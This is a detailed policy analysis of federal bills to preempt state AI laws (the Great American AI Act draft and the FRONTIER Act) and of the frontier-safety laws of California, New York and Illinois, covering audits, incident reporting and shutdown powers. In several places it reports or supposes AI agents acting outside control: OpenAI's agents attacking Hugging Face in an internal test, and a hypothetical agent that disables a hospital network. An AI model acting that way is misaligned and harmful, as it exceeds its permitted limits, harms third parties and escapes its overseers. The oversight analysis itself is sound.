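Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan draft of a preemption bill on 4 June 2026, along with two more members from each party. The 269-page Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

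A state could therefore have punished a landlord for screening tenants with a biased AI system, but could not have told the system's developer how to train it. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists California's training data law, AB 2013, among those the draft would preempt, along with part of SB 942, a law about identifying AI-generated content. Preempting AB 2013 would have given xAI the relief from that law that a federal judge refused it in March.

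In exchange, the draft would have held developers to national requirements that "closely track" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, and all frontier developers would have had to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers.

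The draft Great American AI Act went beyond SB 53 on audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would have had to hire independent verification organizations licensed by the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would take place twice a year and cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI currently exists only by decision of the Commerce Department, and the draft would have established it by statute, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

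The draft's three-year term is much shorter than the moratorium's ten years, and a fixed end date would have forced Congress to look at the results. But three years is still a long time in AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the attack exposed a gap in the Act's reporting rule. If the draft had been in force, California could not have fixed a gap like that until the three years ended.

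### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026, the same six members turned the draft's sections on frontier AI into a bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. They left out the draft's sections on other subjects, such as AI fraud and AI literacy. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but most of the text was already in the June draft.

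The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three size tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Developers in the larger tiers also have all the duties of those in the smaller tiers.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a transparency report by the time of each release; report critical safety incidents |
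| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed independent verification organization for continuous assessment |

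Much as California's advisers proposed in November, the bill would treat as large some companies that SB 53 exempts from its heaviest duties, because it counts spending as well as revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the bill, said in a statement that tying coverage to investment limits it to a "handful of companies" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

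Federal officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If researchers found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Act might not cover its developer, and only Congress could change that.

### Two kinds of audit

In the yearly compliance audit, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. Federal officials would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company write whatever framework it likes. The auditor and the company could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings.

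A very large developer's verification organization would have the harder job of judging whether the framework, and everything else the company does about catastrophic risk, is good enough. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so the company could not negotiate the wording first. It would see unredacted records and could question staff, and it would have to examine models the company uses only internally.

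Under the bill, a company must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh it, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model might speed up drug research but slightly raise the chance of an engineered epidemic. The bill sets no upper limit on that chance and gives no method for weighing it against the benefits of new medicines, so two careful auditors could disagree about whether to approve the model. The developer would also have an incentive to estimate the benefits optimistically. Much would depend on the assessment plans that auditors must submit to get a licence.

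After a critical report, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the auditor has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to answer or misrepresenting the answer, but no penalty for a company that truthfully answers that it will do nothing. The bill also tells federal officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules could close this gap, but the strength of the audit system would then depend on rules that have not been written.

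The bill would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But protection from lawsuits over carelessness also gives auditors less reason to be careful, so the main check on them would be the threat of losing their licence.

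### Incident reports and emergency orders

The incident rule is broader than California's. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to model weights both count, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

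State attorneys general could sign up to receive these reports and the auditors' findings. That would give California some of the information that Rob Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him. State attorneys general could also sue companies for breaking most of the federal rules. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a company that published its safety framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. However, if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop. An administration friendly to a company could bring a mild case and settle it, which might leave the state unable to pursue its own.

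Under Section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction could, for example, cut off certain users or forbid certain uses. An auditor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The company would have 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days of receipt unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Before the final order, courts could intervene only on constitutional claims. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully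 broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also limit the president, because it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary of commerce refused to act, another department could not use its own emergency powers for that purpose.

### The office in charge

The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, license the auditors and receive the incident reports. The June draft gave most of this work to the director of CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill does not mention CAISI. It adds that the secretary of commerce alone would appoint the under secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate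 confirms them.

The writer suspects that the sponsors simply gave the CAISI director's job a grander title. The arrangement still matters because the secretary who appoints this official would also decide on emergency orders. Senators could not ask a nominee how strict the rules would be or whether the nominee had worked for an AI company. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill.

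### Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) contains the preemption. Under it, no state or local government could "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety policies and test results;
- outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, including any duty to obtain certification or give an auditor access to a model;
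- developers' reports to government bodies about safety or security incidents.

This list is much narrower than "AI development". For example, it omits the power to shut down a model and limits on recursive self-improvement. But the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, while Section 9 has no end date.

The word "new" is the main difficulty. If it means obligations created after the federal Act, SB 53 would stay in force, but California could not strengthen the parts that Section 9 covers. If it means obligations that federal law does not already impose, California could keep only the duties that match the federal ones. A developer would argue that every duty is new when a state first imposes it, and that reading would preempt the matching duties too.

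The sponsors seem to have intended something close to what that developer would argue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published with the bill, describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The word "enforce" supports this reading, since a state can only enforce a law it already has. But judges start from a statute's text, which does not include the summary. If Congress wants to displace SB 53, the safest course would be to delete the word "new".

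The preemption is broader than the federal duties when it comes to incident reports. The preemption clauses on disclosure and audits apply only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models, but the clause on incident reports applies to safety incidents involving any "AI model". For example, a company that makes a small model for reading X-rays would owe no incident report under the Act because it used far less than 10^26 operations. A state law that required AI developers to report dangerous failures might still be preempted, so the company would not have to report under either law.

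Section 9 would also take effect before most of the federal duties. It has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 March 2027, large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and have their first compliance audits, and the government would have until late August 2027 to set up its system for incident reports. Very large developers would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If Section 9 displaced SB 53, the public could have fewer protections for a year than it has now. Congress could avoid this by delaying the preemption until each federal duty was in force.

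### What the savings clauses protect

Section 9(c) would preserve four kinds of state law. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, which should cover the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute that Bonta is using against OpenAI. They could regulate the businesses and people who use AI, without imposing duties on developers over how they build, test or release their models. They could protect minors from harm caused by AI systems. They could also set rules for how state agencies buy and use AI.

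The protection for minors is broader than the one for laws on the use of AI because it has no exception for duties on developers. California could require a developer to build parental controls into a chatbot, but not necessarily a similar feature to protect adults.

The airbag case in 2000 exposed a weakness in these clauses. Section 9(c) applies only to the reading of "this section", so it limits what Section 9 displaces but not what a court might infer from the rest of the Act. A company facing a state injunction against its model could argue that Congress meant the emergency process in Section 8 to be the only way to stop a model. The argument would not be especially strong, because Section 8 is exclusive only for federal officials. Adding a sentence that extends the savings clauses to the whole Act would weaken it further.

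### Supporters and opponents

Obernolte and Trahan argued for a national standard in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They called many of the state efforts serious work but argued that AI's risks cross state lines. They also said that a policy can last only if both parties write it. Risks that cross state lines are a good reason for a federal law, but they do not explain why states should be barred from requiring more. To justify that limit, the sponsors rely on the cost to companies of following different state laws.

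On 16 June 2026, a group of state legislators made up of 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress to demand that it remove the preemption from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that it would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly. Two Massachusetts legislators, Michael Moore and Tricia Farley-Bouvier, raised concerns with Trahan directly, and Moore joined a warning that the plan could severely weaken the state's consumer protections, including its data privacy laws. The July bill addresses some of that criticism because its preemption covers only laws about frontier safety and incident reports.

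House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it within two days. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A preemption bill can therefore lose the votes of members who want stricter regulation as well as those who want Washington to leave the states alone.

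Safety groups have mostly liked the federal duties and disliked the preemption. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who later praised much of California's November report, judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he concluded that its "sweeping" preemption made it worse than no bill. He wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than abandon it. The sponsors narrowed the preemption that month.

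Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Nicholas Garcia, who wrote the group's analysis, argued that frontier models need binding rules during development as well as before and after release. In another release from Trahan's office, republished by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813, which proposed the same idea at the state level.

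Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied. Its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for a whistleblower to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, also counted the whistleblower protections among the losses from the June draft. This omission is hard to defend, because the first sign that a company has misled its auditor may come from an employee, and the sponsors had already written the protections once.

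AI companies have reasons both to support and to oppose the federal bill. The Washington Examiner reported that the industry resisted the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules, and quoted a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". Smaller developers would gain the most from the July version, because they would escape state rules on the covered subjects and have few federal duties. The largest developers would get one set of rules but face the strictest audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked California to put auditors inside laboratories, so audits alone are unlikely to turn them against a federal bill.

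### Trahan's call for a floor

On 19 November 2026, the day after Newsom released his recommendations, Trahan published a section-by-section summary that calls for federal AI rules to be a floor that states could go beyond, as Newsom had asked of Congress. Four months earlier, she had sponsored a bill whose Section 9 works as a ceiling in three subject areas.

Congress could make this change with little redrafting by deleting Section 9(b) and adding that states may enforce stricter requirements. The federal audits, incident reports and emergency orders could stay as they are. A developer would then send its incident report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and, if California adopted the deadline its advisers want, to the state within 48 hours.

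Careful drafters would also define "stricter." A state rule that required companies to publish details of a security flaw would be stricter about disclosure, but it might defeat the purpose of a federal provision that lets companies redact such details for public safety. Without guidance from Congress, a court could strike down the state rule for obstructing the federal one, despite the floor.

A federal minimum that states could exceed would be much harder politically, because Republican sponsors offered national audits and emergency powers partly in exchange for a single standard. Companies that accepted strict federal audits to avoid fifty sets of state rules would also have less reason to support the bill. But the change would remove the main objection of the 203 state legislators and of most safety groups. Democrats will control the House from January, so Trahan will no longer need Republican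 support to pass a bill there.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, write that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. They expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

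Pending bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Unless it passes the FRONTIER Act in its last weeks, a member will have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and committees will have to start over. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which tracks the bill up to September, lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees on the same day. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

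From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. Axios predicted in June that if they won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan one as the main proposal. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who is in line to lead it, published one alternative, a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. On the same day a House Democrat circulated another, a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

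A ceiling like the one in Section 9 is therefore less likely to pass than it was in July, but Democrats cannot enact a floor alone. They will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override his veto (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes). Trump opposed federal AI legislation in the autumn, and a floor would leave in force the state laws he has spent a year trying to remove.

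If neither side compromises, Congress will pass nothing and SB 53 will stay in force, which would hurt California less than it would hurt the companies that want one national rule. The annual defence bill might end the deadlock. Republicans tried to use it to block state laws in 2025, and Democrats could add federal safety duties to the next one, because a president who objected to those duties would have to veto the whole bill to stop them.

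## New York, Illinois and the argument about a patchwork of state laws

The main argument for overriding state AI laws is that companies cannot sensibly follow different rules in every state. Trump complained of fifty sets of rules in his December 2025 order, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cite the cost of differing laws to justify barring states from adding their own. Most of these complaints are about AI laws in general. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed comprehensive laws on the safety of frontier models, and New York and Illinois took most of their text from California's SB 53.

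### How New York and Illinois followed California

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 was much stricter than the final law. It barred companies from deploying a model in the state if the model posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, required broader incident reports and set higher fines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and the amendment became law in March 2026. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that many passages of the final text copy California's SB 53. Hochul gave no public reason for the change, but Phillips-Robins and Singer thought she probably expected less resistance from the industry to the amended version.

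Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on 6 July 2026. It starts from the same text and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

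| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety plan | Large developers publish and follow a framework on ten topics | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same topics as California |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
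| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office can fine unregistered developers | Attorney general; a state agency can fine unregistered developers |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
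| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework and met the Act's disclosure rules, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying or note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

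Some people who are usually wary of regulation accept the compulsory transparency that the three laws share. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls it "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute, a conservative think tank, published an article criticizing New York's original bill in 2025, so its support for the approach carries some weight.

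### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer with customers in all three states learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of an agent. The agent has disabled part of a hospital's network, and a patient has been injured as a result. All three laws require a report when loss of control of a frontier model causes bodily injury. The developer must notify:

- an office in New York's Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March;
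- the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Illinois attorney general, also by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March;
- California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 16 March.

Each state requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and its form must also cover whether the model was in internal use. The developer could write one short report and send it to all four offices on Thursday. If patients were still in danger, the developer would also have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The wording of this duty is almost identical in the three laws, so one call might satisfy them all.

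The three laws differ on when the deadline starts to run. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, but in Illinois it starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If engineers saw convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Saturday, the Illinois deadline would be 9 a.m. on Tuesday. New York's law gives 72 hours from either a reasonable belief or a firm determination but doesn't specify which applies if they come on different days, so a cautious company would use the earlier one.

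A developer that missed all three deadlines could owe up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. If it did so again, the maximum would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois allow higher penalties for later violations.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, and California decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it. If nobody had been hurt, the developer would probably have had nothing to report in any of the three states. Pritzker signed the Illinois law 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Uniform laws are easier to follow, but in this case New York and Illinois also copied a mistake in California's definition.

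### What compliance costs

There appears to be no public figure for what developers have spent complying with SB 53. The closest estimate is for New York's original bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an article published by AEI, Rinehart (2025) used several AI language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

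Even the highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for a company of this size. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a study of California's privacy rules, it would cost about $283,000, less than 0.06% of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. The bill Rinehart tested also included outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky models, neither of which is in the final law.

His method is not very reliable, however. Rinehart's earlier AEI article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), applied it to the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's executive order. The three language models' first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. The government had estimated 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 each, and industry groups called that far too low. Rinehart himself described all such estimates as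 "heroic".

These figures also don't measure the burden of a patchwork, which is the extra work that a second or third state creates. If a company spent 2,000 hours on California's law and 200 more on each of the other two, an equally strict federal law that replaced all three would save only 400 of the 2,400 hours. Preemption would save much more if Congress didn't replace the state laws, but most of that saving would come from weaker regulation rather than uniformity.

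Opponents of state laws often cite much larger numbers. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited a Common Sense Institute study that projected Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, used an economic model to estimate that strict AI rules could cost Florida $38 billion a year. Both projections are about broad rules for the use of AI across the economy, such as in hiring and lending, so they are of very little use for estimating the effects of laws whose main duties fall on a handful of developers. Colorado replaced its Act before it took effect, so nobody can check the Colorado projection against what happened.

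The number of state bills is a poor measure too. Crenshaw counted more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025 alone. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that researchers at the university removed nearly 400 irrelevant entries from a national database and counted 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which only 175 became law.

### Start-ups and innovation

Supporters of preemption often say that differing state laws hurt small companies most. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state while start-ups cannot, and that Chinese competitors follow one national set of rules. The argument about start-ups is plausible for laws like Colorado's, which applied to companies of any size. A ten-person company selling hiring software in 20 states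 could have to learn a different definition of discrimination for each one.

The revenue threshold in the frontier laws mostly spares start-ups, and a start-up that builds a product on another company's model usually has no obligations under them. One possible exception is a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because all three laws count the computing power of the original training run. Read literally, the laws could require it to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. The states could easily fix this by stating that the original developer is responsible.

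There is also little sign that SB 53 has slowed the largest developers. Ziosi, Singer and their colleagues at Carnegie wrote that AI had made "striking advances" in mathematics, coding and other areas in the year after the law passed. Progress might have been faster without the law, but any slowdown was not large enough to be obvious.

### Whether the laws have converged

Lawyers disagree about whether three similar laws make a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from a third law firm, calls New York's version "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline.

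The first view fits the text of the laws better. A developer can use almost the same safety framework and transparency report in all three states, and these documents take far more work than an incident report. The reporting deadlines differ, but a company can meet all of them by reporting early. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February that the fears of those who wanted preemption had not come true for frontier AI. Singer had helped with the report that led to SB 53, so he had a reason to welcome its spread, but anyone can confirm the similarity by comparing the statutes.

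Trump's order offers some support for this view. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that a leaked draft named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the version Trump signed did not mention it.

The two states' rules could still diverge without a vote in either legislature. New York's office can write regulations and may consider requiring further reporting, such as information about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar general power under SB 53.

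California, New York and Illinois already treat federal standards differently. All three can let a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead of their own, but New York requires a copy of each federal report, and Illinois will accept only a standard that also requires independent audits. Federal guidance that covers only incident reporting might therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

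California and Illinois evidently also saw some value in avoiding a patchwork of rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois bars its local governments from regulating frontier models at all. Cities, however, have much less capacity than states to oversee AI companies.

### Following the strictest law everywhere

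A company can avoid much of the cost of differing state laws by following the strictest requirements everywhere. It could report every incident within 72 hours, hire the auditor that Illinois requires and publish the results. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers would give up that business to avoid an audit.

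This works when one state's rule is stricter than another's, but not when the rules are incompatible. For example, one state might require a company to publish a security flaw within a week while another forbids publication until the company has fixed it. The three frontier laws contain no obvious conflict of this kind.

Even if companies can comply, there is a political objection that when a developer follows the strictest state's law everywhere, that state's legislators in effect make policy for people who cannot vote for them. California's law was the model for the other two, but it no longer has the strictest rules on deadlines, audits or repeat penalties. From 2028, Texans will be able to read an audit of whether OpenAI kept its safety promises, which only Illinois required. This seems a small imposition on Texas, which loses nothing from the audit.

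### States as trials for a national law

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus among states around publishing safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

However, this argument is in tension with the claim that the laws have converged, because states that all pass the same law learn less than states that try different ones. The same few companies also operate in all three states, so researchers cannot compare developers covered by Illinois's audits with similar developers that are not. They will mostly have to compare each company's behaviour before and after the audits begin.

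Much of the evidence will also arrive slowly. The states keep individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The redacted audits may be more informative, because the public will be able to read one for each company. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's preemption before 2028, it might end this trial before the first state audit, although the bill would replace the state audits with federal ones.

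### Whether the November proposals would widen the differences

Some of California's November proposals would change little for a company that already operates in all three states. A 48-hour reporting deadline would be a day shorter than New York's and Illinois's, but the company could send all three states the same report within two days. Under a wider definition of a reportable incident, only California would require reports of some escapes, but the company could choose to tell the other states too.

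Compulsory testing would add work, because California's auditors would apply state-written standards that Illinois does not have. One firm could do the work for both states if it met both states' requirements. The cost would rise sharply if New York and Illinois then wrote their own standards and each required a different test for the same danger. The three states could prevent that by accepting one another's tests, much as all three already allow for federal incident-reporting standards.

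An emergency shutdown is a different kind of burden because a company may not be able to confine it to one state. Blocking Californian users would not stop an agent running in a Texas data centre from attacking a bank. To end the attack, the developer might have to switch the model off everywhere, and a hospital in Ohio would lose a service because of a decision by Californian officials. The order could also benefit people outside California, since the hospital might be the agent's next target.

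The problem would grow if other states adopted the same power. Suppose ten states could each order a shutdown, and each had a 2% chance of doing so by mistake each year. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be about 18%. Following the strictest state would then mean following whichever one most readily ordered shutdowns. A single federal decision-maker would avoid this, but no federal official has that power today. In the meantime, California could limit the effect on other states by using measures short of a full shutdown.

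A cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would have an even wider effect. If California allowed a laboratory to use up to 20% of its computing power to automate AI research and New York allowed up to 10%, a laboratory subject to both laws would have to stay within the 10% limit, and customers in the other 48 states would get the resulting model too.

California would also have to decide where its cap applied. If the cap covered only research done in the state, a company could move that research to Nevada. If it covered every model sold in California, the state would be regulating laboratories all over the country. New York's law shows how far a state might try to go, because it covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A safety-report requirement with that reach adds some paperwork for a developer, but a cap on RSI with the same reach could determine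 how fast the developer's next model improved.

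## Which California proposals would survive federal preemption

No federal statute currently blocks any of the five main proposals in California's November 2026 report. The preemption bills in Congress would block some of them, but the bills differ in which ones. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would block a cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) but leave much of a shutdown power intact. The FRONTIER Act would block compulsory audits but probably not the cap.

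In the table, "survives" means that no federal statute would displace the proposal. A developer could still challenge it under the Constitution.

| Proposal | No federal statute | June draft's three-year preemption | FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards | Survives: there is no federal standard to conflict with | Preempted for training and testing before release; probably survives for released models | Probably survives: safety limits are not on the list, but disclosure rules are | Survives where stricter than the federal rule |
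| Independent testing | Survives: federal testing is voluntary, so a company can do both | Preempted before release; doubtful afterwards | Preempted: the list covers audits, certification and access to models | Survives if it adds to federal tests; doubtful if it replaces them with different ones |
| Incident reporting | Survives: there is no federal duty to report | Doubtful: may depend on whether the model has been released | Preempted, except perhaps for duties older than the Act | Survives, unless California's deadline falls later |
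| Shutdown authority | Survives, unless the president uses an emergency statute | Probably survives for a released model; preempted for one still in development | Probably survives: not on the list, but doubtful if federal officials have cleared the model | Probably survives; doubtful if the model also protects people |
| RSI cap | Survives | Preempted: it limits how developers build models | Cap probably survives; the duty to disclose computing power does not | Probably survives, though there is no federal cap to compare it with |

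Trump's December 2025 order does not change the first column. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) describes the order's legal basis as limited. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, calls the theories behind the administration's lawsuits "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception concerns a model's answers, so it hardly applies to these proposals.

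California may keep this freedom for some time. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### The June draft and the line at release

The June draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock quotes its definition of development, which covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A cap on RSI and a rule that put auditors in a laboratory to test partly trained models would both regulate these activities.

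The draft exempts activities after deployment from preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the distribution, offering and use of AI systems among the exempt activities, so California could probably order a company to withdraw a released chatbot. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. An order to stop that test would have regulated development, so the shutdown power would probably be preempted in the kind of case that led California to propose it.

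Rewording the cap as a rule about sales would not help much. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice, citing a 2012 Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses. California had banned slaughtering animals that could not walk and selling their meat. The Court held that federal law preempted the sales ban too, because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If California banned the sale of any model whose developer had used more than 20% of its computing power to automate research, a judge would probably treat the ban as a command to laboratories. Bullock acknowledges that there is no firm precedent, because no existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

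It is less clear whether incident reporting requirements would survive. DLA Piper thought the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said it would "federalize" them. Yet a duty to report that a released model has attacked a hospital does not obviously regulate anything the developer did before release. A court might find the duty preempted for unreleased models but not for released ones, and companies would then dispute which category an incident fell into.

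If the draft had become law on 1 March 2027, the ban would have lasted until 1 March 2030. Because states also could not have "established" a forbidden law during that time, California probably could not have passed a cap in 2029 to take effect when the ban ended. Bullock cared more about this lost time than about the existing laws. He expected the risks to justify state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had been politically unrealistic in 2026.

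### What Section 9(b) would leave California

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. This would clearly cover two of California's proposals, independent testing and wider incident reporting. The word "new" may or may not apply to SB 53, but it must cover duties that California has not yet enacted.

Safety standards are not on the U.S. House of Representatives bill's list of preempted subjects, so California could require a developer to protect its model weights against a skilled thief. But the state could not easily check compliance, because it could not make the developer publish evidence of it or hire an auditor to confirm it. The bill would preempt both requirements because it covers audits of compliance with any requirement that relates to reducing catastrophic risk.

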